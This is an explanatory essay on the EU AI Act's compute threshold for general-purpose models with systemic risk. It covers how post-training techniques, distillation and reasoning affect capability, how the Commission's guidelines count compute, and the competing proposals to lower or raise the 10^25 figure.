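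Some harms have a well-documented link to scale. Hooker cites research which found that larger models tend to produce more toxic text and harmful associations, and that they memorise more rare details from their data, which makes leaks of private information more likely. These effects appear far below 10^25 operations, in many models outside the Act's upper tier. That tier is mainly meant for other dangers, such as cyberattacks, and she thought their relation to compute was too uncertain to support an exact threshold.

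Cyberattacks are also the area where later measurements come closest to a test. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the best downloadable model on its index of hacking-related benchmarks, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The ability evidently spreads quickly, but the comparison is by date and doesn't show how much compute was needed to reach it. The same month, Epoch AI published two polls of American adults, from June and September, which found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident since Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5. The polls are weak evidence that harm lags behind ability, because they cover three months and survey individuals, so they would miss most attacks on companies. An attack on the scale that worries legislators would also be rare, so a survey could miss the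 risk until one happened.

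## Capability gained outside the counted training run

Models with equal training compute often score very differently, partly because of what their developers do after pre-training, the long first run that uses most of the compute. Critics argued in 2023 and 2024 that a few later steps that use little compute can add as much ability as a much larger run. Google touched on this when it cited small models trained on the behaviour of larger ones. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, summarises Hooker's argument that a threshold on training compute alone misses optimisation techniques and data quality.

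Some of these steps involve a little extra training. To make a model follow instructions, the developer fine-tunes it on good answers written by people. In fine-tuning on human feedback, people then compare pairs of the model's answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict which answer they prefer and trains the first to produce answers that score highly on the second. A developer can also fine-tune a model to use tools such as a calculator or a search engine. In distillation, a small model trains on a larger one's answers and gains some of its ability without repeating the larger model's training.

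Step-by-step prompting needs no training. The user puts a few solved problems with the reasoning written out into the prompt, and the model writes its own intermediate steps before it answers.

### Gains expressed as training compute

In December 2023, the month of the political deal on the Act, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) quantified the gains from techniques applied outside the counted training run. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, they asked how much more training compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement without the technique. If a model trained with C operations reaches a certain score with the technique, and a model without it would need C′ operations to reach that score, the "compute-equivalent gain" is C′ / C.

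"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" uses scores from published papers to estimate a technique's gain, meaning how many times more training compute would produce the same improvement. On a set of school mathematics problems, step-by-step prompting improved Google's PaLM model with 62 billion parameters by more than moving to the version with 540 billion. Google had trained both on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about nine times the compute, and the gain was about 9. Where no such pair of models existed, the paper interpolated. In one case a technique added 8 percentage points to a score and 200 times the compute added 20, which gives a gain of 200^(8/20), or about 8.

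The table shows some of their results. The one-time cost is the extra training, as a share of the original training compute.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Step-by-step prompting | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
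| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Program that lets a model plan, test and retry (LATS) | Over 10 on programming | None | About 80 times |
| Distillation (Orca) | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers (Minerva) | About 5 on science, over 67 on mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |
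| Fine-tuning on human feedback (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions; none on many language tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" (2023) found that most of the techniques it surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. The extra training usually cost less than 1% of the original. The paper put the compute for GPT-4 at around $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000, which many more organisations can afford. It argued that this would make such techniques hard to govern, and suggested that protective measures should start before a model reaches a level of ability known to be dangerous.

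Davidson and colleagues acknowledged that the individual figures are uncertain. They ran no experiments, and the inventors of a technique may have chosen tests on which it does especially well. A very large gain can also mean that extra compute hardly helps on that test. The gain of 3,900 for InstructGPT is based on how often people preferred its answers, which is what its developers had trained it to improve. For Minerva, one extrapolation gave a gain of 1.2 million on a mathematics test, and Davidson and colleagues conceded that some of these estimates looked implausibly high. They also found smaller gains from step-by-step prompting in newer models. The figures still give the rough size of a typical gain on a particular kind of task.

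A large gain doesn't by itself undermine a compute threshold, because the developers of the biggest models can use the same techniques. Suppose one model was trained with 4 × 10^24 operations and another with 2 × 10^25, and a technique improves both as much as five times the training compute would. They then perform like models trained with 2 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations without the technique, so the second keeps its fivefold lead. Since the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, the objection holds only where small models gain more than large ones. Step-by-step prompting tends to help large models more, and several other techniques start working only once a model is large enough.

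Distillation is the critics' best example, because it needs a better model to learn from and so can't improve the best one. Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters, took about 8 × 10^22 operations to pre-train. Its developers then trained it on six million answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using each answer four times, which took about 2 × 10^21 more operations. Orca roughly matched ChatGPT over a broad range of tests. Davidson and colleagues guessed that ChatGPT had used ten times as much compute, with a range of 4 to 24 times.

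### What the law counts before release

The final Act counts some of this work, since Recital 111 includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation "prior to deployment" in the cumulative compute. The objection that the Act ignores fine-tuning is therefore wrong for what a provider does before release, fair for changes that others make, and partly fair for what the provider does afterwards.

However, including fine-tuning in the count changes the total very little. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta used about 3.5 × 10^23 operations to fine-tune Llama 3 405B on example answers, roughly 1% of the pre-training run. Had Meta trained a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and fine-tuned it in the same proportion, the total would have been 9.1 × 10^24. That is below the threshold even if the fine-tuning had improved some test results as much as five times the training compute would have, because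 the count does not measure capability gains.

Heim and Koessler would have left these steps out altogether and counted only pre-training. They gave three reasons:

- Scaling laws relate a model's performance to its pre-training compute, so nobody has an empirical basis for a rule about the cumulative total.
- Fine-tuning is too small to matter, usually around 1% of pre-training and 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model at 200%.
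- Developers and their customers fine-tune the same model many times, and measuring, reporting and testing each version again would be very burdensome.

They preferred to account for the gains when setting the threshold, and to have evaluators apply such techniques when testing what a model can do.

The second reason soon became outdated. Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek used about 20% of R1's compute on training after pre-training, a shift they say they probably wouldn't have anticipated a year earlier. They recommend counting, by default, all computation that directly updates the final model's parameters. Heim, who had advised against a cumulative count in 2024, co-wrote this 2025 proposal for one. The first reason still has some force, because an operation used for reinforcement learning may improve a model far more or far less than one used for pre-training, and the Act counts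 them equally.

The European Commission settled many of the details in its guidelines of July 2025. Under these guidelines, providers should generally include all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities.

| Counted | Not counted |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other step that updates the model's parameters | Tests and red-teaming that don't improve the model |
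| Generating synthetic data that the public can't access, including data the provider throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| The original training of existing parameters that the provider merges or builds on | Training the larger model in distillation |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as the one that predicts human preferences |
| | Research that only teaches the staff better methods |

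Whether a model exceeds the threshold of 10^25 operations can depend on whether the provider must count the compute used to generate data it later discards. For example, a provider might pre-train a dense model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 6.3 × 10^24 operations. It then uses its own larger model, with 300 billion active parameters, to generate 10 trillion tokens of synthetic training data. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes another 6 × 10^24. The provider keeps the best trillion tokens and trains the smaller model on them, which adds 4 × 10^23. The total is about 1.3 × 10^25, above the threshold. If the provider could count only the compute used to generate the tokens it kept, the total would be 7.3 × 10^24, below the threshold.

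Erben and colleagues had advised against counting the compute used to generate general-purpose synthetic data. A developer might keep one sample in ten or one in a hundred, so the compute used per kept sample varies widely, and the data remain useful for training other models. The Commission chose to count this compute despite the extra record-keeping, at least for data that stay private.

The Act did not count the compute used to train the larger model in distillation, so it largely failed to answer the critics' best example. Counting it would have had odd results, because a small model like Orca would inherit the 2.1 × 10^25 operations estimated for GPT-4 and count as one of the most advanced models in the world. But under the current rule, a distilled model can be much more capable than its own count would lead one to expect, and only a test or a designation by the Commission would bring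 it into the upper tier.

In its guidelines, the Commission went further than the recital on training after release. It treats everything a provider does to a model after pre-training starts, even once the model is on the market, as development of the same model, and expects the provider to track the total compute throughout. A provider that released a model at 9 × 10^24 operations and later trained it with another 2 × 10^24 would have to notify. The provider could object that the recital covers only work "prior to deployment". The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

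### When another company modifies the model

Many of the improvements that worried Davidson and colleagues come from companies that had no part in the original training. The European Commission regards such a company as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

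Training Llama 3 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so the threshold for a company that fine-tunes it to become a provider, a third of that amount, is about 1.3 × 10^25. Fine-tuning takes 6 × 405 billion, or about 2.4 × 10^12, operations per token. A company that fine-tunes the model on 10 billion tokens of legal documents uses 2.4 × 10^22 operations, or 0.06% of the original, and doesn't become a provider. It would have to train on about 5.2 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, a third of the text Meta used.

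If a company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. The draft on which the Commission consulted in spring 2025 was far stricter. According to Pinsent Masons, it would have presumed a company to be a provider once its modification took more than a third of 10^22 operations, whatever the size of the original model. The legal fine-tuning in the example uses seven times that figure. The Commission said it made the threshold relative because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute.

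The one-third rule is very lenient judged by the 2023 evidence. In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, the most compute-intensive technique used about 10% of the original compute and most used under 1%, so none would have made the company that applied it a provider. The Commission expects few modifications to reach a third at present and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking". A change that used little compute and had a dramatic effect could in principle still meet the underlying test of significance, but a company that checked only the compute threshold wouldn't realise it.

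If a company modifies a model using more than a third of the original's training compute, and the original carried systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The company then has to notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties. If the original was below the threshold of 10^25 operations, the modification can push the total over it, since the count includes the compute used to train the original. For example, a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations and modified with another 3 × 10^24 would reach 1.1 × 10^25.

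If a modification uses less than a third of the original model's training compute, any responsibility for it stays with the original provider. The Commission justifies the new duties for larger modifications by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee their effect on systemic risk. This implies that the original provider should foresee the effect of smaller ones, so Meta's risk assessment for Llama 3 405B would have to consider what others might do with modest fine-tuning. If the original model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP and the Commission hasn't designated it as posing systemic risk, nobody has to make such an assessment.

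### Compute spent on answering

No version of the count covers inference-time compute, the operations a model performs when it answers a question. Article 51 counts only the computation "used for its training". Erben and colleagues agree with this limit because the threshold applies to developers, while it is mostly the companies and people using a model who decide how much compute to spend on each answer. A provider also couldn't know the figure before release. If the law added up all answers, the total would mainly measure how many people use the model.

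Answering a question takes a tiny amount of computation next to a training run. DeepSeek's R1, which has 37 billion active parameters, uses about 7.4 × 10^10 operations to write one token. An answer of 500 tokens takes 3.7 × 10^13 operations, and an answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes 7.4 × 10^14, twenty times as much. R1 could write more than 13 billion of the long answers before using 10^25 operations. Yet the extra reasoning may turn a wrong answer into a right one.

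The survey by Davidson and colleagues includes a result in which GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on a set of coding problems by using LATS, a program that had the model propose, test and revise its code at about 80 times the usual compute. Common estimates put training compute at about 2 × 10^24 operations for GPT-3.5 and about 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, so a model below the Act's threshold outperformed one above it. GPT-4 was tested without LATS and would presumably have improved with it too.

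The same computation does count if it takes place during training. Erben and colleagues' clearest example is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained to play the board game Go by having it play against itself. For each move, the program searched through possible continuations using about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while learning from that move took only about 10^11. Under their proposal, the search counts towards training compute because the program learned from its results, whereas a search during a match after training would not count. AlphaGo Zero is not a general-purpose model, so the Act's threshold would not have applied to it, but developers now train language models in a similar way.

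Reasoning models have strengthened the objection since OpenAI released the first version of o1 in September 2024. Developers train these models to write long chains of intermediate steps, so what Davidson and colleagues had treated as a prompting technique became part of the model. The most important evidence is Epoch AI's estimate of how much pre-training compute this training saves. The best single case is R1. If its pre-training took 3.3 × 10^24 operations and made up 80% of the total, its training took about 4.1 × 10^24 operations in all, some two-fifths of the threshold.

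Fine-tuning has also improved very small models. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on school mathematics problems rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning that took about 2% of its original training compute. Models had previously needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80%. But the gain was in one subject, and small models still lack the flexibility to reason across many. Techniques applied after pre-training seem to work broadly only if a model has had enough pre-training. If that is right, compute is still useful for excluding models far below the threshold, but less useful for judging those within a factor of ten of it.

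It is harder to say how much of the recent progress comes from compute spent on answering, which the Act leaves out. Training a model to reason counts towards the Act's cumulative total, so if developers go on spending a larger share of their compute on it, the total will include that compute, but a count of pre-training alone would not. Epoch AI found that scores rose faster once reasoning models arrived, but this doesn't show how much of the change came from better training and how much from longer answers. Erben and colleagues don't measure the effect of longer answers either, and write only that smaller models "might" reach advanced capabilities if users spend more compute on each answer.

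### Whether the rule invites gaming

Critics feared that providers would arrange their training to stay below the threshold of 10^25 operations while building models as capable as those above it. Erben and colleagues share part of this worry. They warn that any legal definition of cumulative compute creates an incentive to find designs that meet its wording but defeat its purpose, so regulators may have to keep revising it. They also discuss providers that underreport their compute or don't report a training run at all.

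Some of what critics call gaming is ordinary progress in methods, which Heim and Koessler distinguish from evasion. Companies would pursue it without any law because it saves money, though the threshold may add a little to that incentive. The threshold could also discourage useful methods that use a lot of compute. For example, when a developer merges several separately trained models, the guidelines count the compute used for all of them, although the merged model may be only slightly better than each.

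The law's first protection is a broad definition of which compute counts. The European Commission starts from the rule that everything contributing to a model's capabilities counts toward the total, so a provider can't leave out a new technique merely because no list mentions it. The Commission can also revise the list of exclusions as methods change.

The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk. If the model passed the threshold and its provider failed to notify the Commission, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, and the provider risks a fine. If the model is really below the threshold but as capable as the leading ones, the Commission can designate it under the criteria of Annex XIII. The duties then begin only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision, and the provider has broken no rule by staying below the threshold. A company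 that followed the exact wording of the counting rule would therefore gain some time, and might avoid the duties altogether if nobody examined its model closely.

Erben and colleagues suggested finding such models by investigating any that perform unusually well for their declared compute. This would be a sensible reason to ask questions, but good fine-tuning or distillation produces the same pattern, so the check would also flag honest providers. They also wanted each provider to estimate its compute from both the hardware and the model's design, so that a large discrepancy would stand out, but the Commission lets providers choose one method.

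Their chapter on verification describes under-reporting and undeclared runs as things that providers might do, and names no company that has done either. R1's position below the threshold isn't evidence of gaming, because a developer that was short of chips or money would also have tried to use less compute. Most developers don't publish how much compute they used at each stage of training, so outsiders would have trouble recognising gaming. The AI Office can demand the figures.

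## Where the line was drawn and the reasons given for it

The legal consequences of a provider's operation count depend on the legislators' choice of 10^25 as the threshold. Critics complained that nobody had explained the choice. Others accepted a compute threshold but wanted it ten times lower, and by 2025 one large company wanted it ten times higher.

### What the legislators published

The negotiators turned to compute late. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis published in provisional form soon after the December 2023 deal, they discussed thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 operations before settling on 10^25. A model with one billion parameters reaches 10^21 after about 170 billion training tokens, and renting the chips for that run would cost about $700 at the price Heim and Koessler assumed for 2024. The highest threshold discussed, 10^26, is nearly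 five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4.

The same analysis traces the idea of regulating by compute to the "Center for AI Governance", presumably the Oxford institute where Heim and Koessler wrote their defence of the idea. It also quotes a July 2023 paper that gave 10^26 operations as an example of the level above which a model might show "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". President Biden's executive order used that figure three months later, and the EU's negotiators chose one ten times lower.

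Recital 111 explains why the Act uses compute, but not how the negotiators arrived at the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. It also says the AI Office should consult scientists, industry and civil society about later changes to the threshold.

The European Commission came closest to giving a reason in its published questions and answers on general-purpose models. It described the threshold as "reflecting the state of the art" and tied systemic risk to the most advanced models "at any given point in time", which may bring new risks.

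On this explanation, 10^25 operations marks where the leading models stood in 2023. The estimates are consistent with this, since they put GPT-3.5 at about 2 × 10^24 operations and GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25, and 10^25 is the only power of ten between them. A threshold of 10^24 would have included GPT-3.5, which GPT-4 had already overtaken, while 10^26 would have left GPT-4 out. But 5 × 10^24 or 1.5 × 10^25 would also have separated the two models, and the negotiators published no comparison of the alternatives. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's compute, so anyone who placed the threshold just below that model was relying on outside estimates.

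The Commission published the Act's impact assessment in 2021 with its original proposal. The assessment estimated that high-risk uses would make up between 5% and 15% of AI applications. Because the proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, the assessment didn't estimate how many models a compute threshold would catch or how often it would catch the wrong ones.

The legislators gave reasons for using compute, and the Commission gave one for placing the threshold near the best models of the day, so the charge that the legislators gave no reasons is too broad. But nobody published a reason for the exact number, or evidence that it was a strong predictor of capabilities and risk, which is the standard set in the recital.

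Lawmakers often settle on round numbers, and a threshold without a derivation can still work, but it is harder to know when to change it. The Digital Services Act ties its threshold of 45 million users to the size of the EU's population, so anyone can tell when it needs adjusting. The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations has no such formula, so nobody can calculate when it has gone out of date.

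### Hacker's proposal of 10^24

Two days after the deal, Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina in Frankfurt (Oder), called the threshold too high in his *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023). He knew of only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and "perhaps one or two other models" above it. He asked the Commission to lower the figure to 10^24 by delegated act, so that the upper tier would include GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard. These models were already on the market and, in his view, showed systemic risks.

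Hacker did not object to compute as a measure. The table uses estimates from earlier sections to compare the effects his threshold would have had with those of the Act's threshold and the 10^26 threshold that Microsoft later requested. The last two estimates are approximate.

| Model | Estimated operations | Above 10^24 | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Llama 2 | 7.6 × 10^23 | No | No | No |
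| Qwen3-8B | 1.7 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-3.5 | 2 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 3-70B | 7.9 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-4.5 | 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The lower threshold would have covered R1, the best example of a leading model that falls outside the Act's presumption of systemic risk. It would also have covered Qwen3-8B, which has only eight billion parameters, so by 2025 the tier would have included small models as well as the strongest ones.

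The Act's definitions are a larger problem for Hacker. They tie systemic risk to capabilities that match those of the most advanced models, which GPT-3.5 no longer had once GPT-4 was out. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, but only to reflect the state of the art, and it can't rewrite the definition. If it had adopted 10^24 in 2024, providers of models like GPT-3.5 could have rebutted the presumption just by showing that their models were less capable than the most advanced ones. Such rebuttals would have been routine, though the Act treats them as exceptional.

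Hacker used a different idea of systemic risk, based on how much damage a model can do rather than how it ranks against other models. He pointed to malicious software, terrorism with biological or chemical weapons, and weak security that spreads from a model into the products built on it. If GPT-3.5 could contribute to those harms, GPT-4's release did not reduce them. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* raises a related doubt about whether "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities and "high-impact" capabilities are the same thing. It also raises the possibility that the law would ignore a known risk of smaller models, even after that risk had become systemic, because it wasn't specific to the most advanced models.

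He asserted that GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard posed dangers of this kind but cited no tests of them. His statement was a short reaction to a political agreement whose final text didn't yet exist.

### Demands for more duties

Much of Hacker's criticism would apply even if compute measured risk perfectly. He called the minimum standards for ordinary general-purpose models, which cover transparency and copyright, "extremely toothless", and wanted every provider to protect its model against attack, test it adversarially and run a system for preventing illegal output. The Verfassungsblog article also called for every provider to do adversarial testing.

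These demands go back to the European Parliament's position of June 2023. As *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* recounts, the Parliament wanted the developer of every foundation model to identify likely harms to health, rights, the environment and democracy, and to reduce them with the help of independent experts. The December deal kept duties to evaluate models and mitigate risks only for the upper tier. The position of the threshold therefore mattered far more than it would have under the Parliament's text, which would have required testing even for models just below it.

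Hacker defended duties on developers by arguing from the economics of law that responsibility should fall on whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply. If a model tends to produce dangerous medical advice, its developer can correct the fault once, whereas otherwise a thousand companies that build on the model would each have to find and correct it. The argument is a good reply to the industry groups that wanted to regulate only uses. But it applies equally to models trained with 10^23 and 10^25 operations, so it supports wider duties and does not help in choosing a threshold.

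His strictest proposal was for models that anyone can download. Because users can easily remove their safeguards, he would have banned the open release of models trained with around 10^23 operations or more and allowed access only through a hosted service. This rule would have stopped Meta from openly releasing the largest Llama 2 model. Elsewhere in the statement he proposed minimum standards for open models from 10^24 operations upwards, but these would have applied to few models if open release were already banned from 10^23.

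His other proposals concern how well the upper tier works. He wanted outsiders to take part in adversarial testing and approved researchers to have a right to examine models, based on a similar right in the Digital Services Act. This access would also have produced evidence about models below the threshold, which the AI Office knows least about.

### What a lower threshold would cost

Companies had warned that duties on models would burden European start-ups. In reply, Hacker cited a study by The Future Society that estimated compliance costs at roughly 1% of total development costs for models trained with about 10^24 operations, such as Bard or ChatGPT. He concluded that smaller European developers, including Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha, could and should pay them.

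Unlike DigitalEurope's figure of €300,000, this estimate concerns the right duties, but an estimate for Bard doesn't transfer easily to a start-up. Much of the cost of compliance is pay for the specialists who test the model and write the reports, and that pay doesn't fall in proportion to the size of the project. If their work costs $500,000, it is 1% of a $50 million project and 10% of a $5 million one.

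The share also rises over time for a given amount of compute. At the prices used earlier, renting chips for 10^24 operations cost about $700,000 in 2024 and would cost about $360,000 in 2026. The share rises more slowly than these prices suggest, because total development cost includes much more than the final run, such as salaries, data and failed experiments. Still, a 10^24 threshold that left out small firms in 2023 would leave out fewer of them each year. The same is true of a 10^25 threshold, although it would leave out more of them to begin with.

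### Microsoft's proposal of 10^26

By 2025 the pressure was to raise the threshold. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, the industry paper that accepted compute as an imperfect proxy, asked the Commission to raise it to 10^26. Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the paper to the federal economics ministry on 23 June 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), an extract from the German parliament's lobbying register.

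Microsoft argued that the threshold was "too blunt" and covered less capable models than the legislators had intended. It wanted it changed, ideally before 2 August 2025, when the duties for general-purpose models began to apply, but sent the paper to the ministry less than six weeks before that date.

The company had an obvious interest in a smaller upper tier, but its main point follows from the Act. In December 2023, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP was one of the best three or four in the world. If dozens of models pass that threshold, many of them can't "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, however much compute they used.

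However, Microsoft's proposed threshold of 10^26 would have missed many of the models the tier exists for. Epoch AI found that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, or less than about 6 × 10^25 operations. Those models are above the current threshold but below Microsoft's. The Commission would have had to identify them by benchmark or by individual decision, which takes longer than a presumption and invites disputes over each model.

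Microsoft also pointed out that a hard threshold can discourage safety work. Fine-tuning a model to refuse harmful requests updates its parameters, which adds to its compute count. A provider at 9.95 × 10^24 operations that used another 10^23 on such training would reach 1.005 × 10^25 and take on all the extra duties. Microsoft wanted to drop the rule that added an original model's compute to that of later modifications. The Commission's final guidelines removed most of the problem for companies that modify another developer's model, because they don't become providers if the modification takes less than a third of the original compute. The original developer still has a reason to avoid such training, but only if its model is within a few per cent of the threshold.

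France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, which they hoped would ease the burden on their own companies, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Easing that burden is a coherent industrial policy, but it isn't a ground for changing the number under Article 51(3), which refers to technological developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". People with no stake in a French or German developer also supported a revision. Bertuzzi names Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI, among the experts who backed both a revision and a mechanism for rebuttal.

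### A fixed number for a moving standard

The number of models above the threshold is growing, because the threshold is fixed while larger training runs get cheaper. Hacker counted perhaps four in December 2023, and Heim and Koessler counted at least four in July 2024. In April 2026 Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months. These figures can't be compared exactly, since Hacker listed only the models he knew of and Bertuzzi reported an expectation, but the increase is clear.

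Article 51(3) requires thresholds to reflect the state of the art, but the Act's supporters interpret this differently. If 10^25 represents the leading models, the Commission should raise it as the largest training runs grow. If it represents what GPT-4-class models could do in 2023, the Commission should lower it as better methods reduce the compute needed for the same abilities. The table shows how far apart the two readings would put the threshold if the largest runs grew fourfold a year, as Heim and Koessler reported, and the compute needed for a given performance fell to a third each year.

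| December | The Act | Keeping pace with the largest runs | Holding on to 2023 performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 2024 | 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 2025 | 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 2026 | 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^23 |

By the end of 2026 the thresholds given by the two readings differ by a factor of about 1,700. For 2025, each reading gives a threshold close to one that was proposed. Microsoft's 10^26 is close to the compute used in the largest training runs in the middle of that year. Hacker's 10^24, which he proposed two years earlier, is close to the compute needed at the end of 2025 to reach 2023 performance.

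The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, which favours the reading that the threshold should rise with the leading models. However, the compute used in the largest training runs is a poor guide to which models are most advanced, because developers learned to get more capability from less compute, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. A threshold that rose fourfold every year would soon have excluded some of the best models in the world.

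Someone worried about weapons has more reason to prefer the falling threshold, although it would cover many of the open models that small companies and universities train. By December 2026 it would be less than four times the 10^23 operations at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose, leaving little reason for a separate upper tier.

### Ways of updating the threshold

The simplest way to update the threshold is a delegated act that replaces 10^25 with another number. The Commission can make this change on its own, and providers would know the new rule before training. But the new number would start to become outdated immediately, and the Commission would have to repeat the argument every year or two. If the number were raised, the presumption would also stop covering some models that are no less capable than before. At 10^26, it would no longer cover Llama 3 405B,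 whose parameters anyone can still download.

Hooker proposed a threshold that adjusts to the models released each year. A strict version might cover any model that used at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. A provider planning a run would then not know in advance whether the duties applied, because that would depend on its rivals' secret plans. This advance knowledge is the advantage that defenders of a compute threshold value most. Publishing one figure a year would avoid the problem, especially if each model stayed subject to the figure in force when its training began. Erben and colleagues, in their study for the Commission's research centre, recommended something similar, with regular review periods and continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. They also proposed that providers notify the authorities when they commit resources to pre-training. The date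 of that notice would be a natural one for fixing the applicable figure.

A composite index of test scores would move away from compute. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), another study for the research centre, sets out such an index. According to its abstract in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, the authority picks a varied set of tests of general ability, such as GPQA Diamond, HumanEval (a set of programming problems) and the hardest level of MATH. Principal components analysis, a statistical method, then finds the weights that best summarise how models differ across the tests. This works because models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. The weighted scores give a single measure of capability, and any model that reaches the score of a chosen reference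 model counts as having high-impact capabilities.

A simplified version, using scores from an earlier section and equal weights, shows how much the reference model matters.

| Model | Estimated operations | GPQA Diamond | MATH Level 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 51% | 45% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 45% | 39% | 42% |
| Llama 3-70B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 38% | 22% | 30% |
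| Gemma 2 27B | 2.1 × 10^24 | 35% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 33% | 21% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.3 × 10^23 | 32% | 18% | 25% |

Five of the six models qualify when GPT-4 is the reference, including Gemma 2 27B, which was trained with a fifth of the compute in the Act's threshold, but only Llama 3.1-405B qualifies when it is itself the reference. The index distinguishes the two Llama 70B models, which the compute count treats as identical, and it would also detect distillation. But under the study's proposal, the enforcement authority would choose the reference model on legal, policy and risk grounds. The negotiators made the same judgement when they picked 10^25, and an authority that didn't publish its reasons would face the same complaint they did.

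An index also requires a trained model, and the authority has to replace the index's tests as models reach the top scores. An index therefore fits better alongside the compute threshold than in its place. Article 51(3) already lets the Commission add benchmarks and indicators by delegated act. The Commission could keep the compute threshold, which providers can check before training, and use an index to find models like R1 afterwards.

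The two studies belong to a series of six. The European Commission had its research centre assemble outside experts for this work between September 2024 and June 2025, in cooperation with the AI Office. The results informed the guidelines of July 2025, but each study carries a notice that it doesn't necessarily reflect the Commission's position.

### The threshold in 2026

The Commission planned to use the AI Board's meeting on 18 September 2025 to brief member states' representatives on updating the threshold. Bertuzzi reported that the Commission preferred to handle this separately from the wider simplification of the EU's digital rules. By April 2026 it had still not committed to an update. Bertuzzi described the issue as an early test of whether the Act can adapt to the market without becoming unpredictable for companies.

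The simplification left the threshold unchanged. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) reproduces the amending regulation as the Parliament adopted it on 16 June. The regulation amends nothing between Articles 50 and 56, so the classification rule in Article 51 stays the same. It adds a requirement that the AI Office receive adequate resources for enforcement, which matters more as the number of models the office supervises grows.

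The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, it gave companies more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk systems but did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. The European Commission's consolidated text of that date marks every amended passage. Article 51 is unmarked, and its threshold is still 10^25. The threshold was still based on the technology of 2023 when the Commission gained the power to fine providers six days later.
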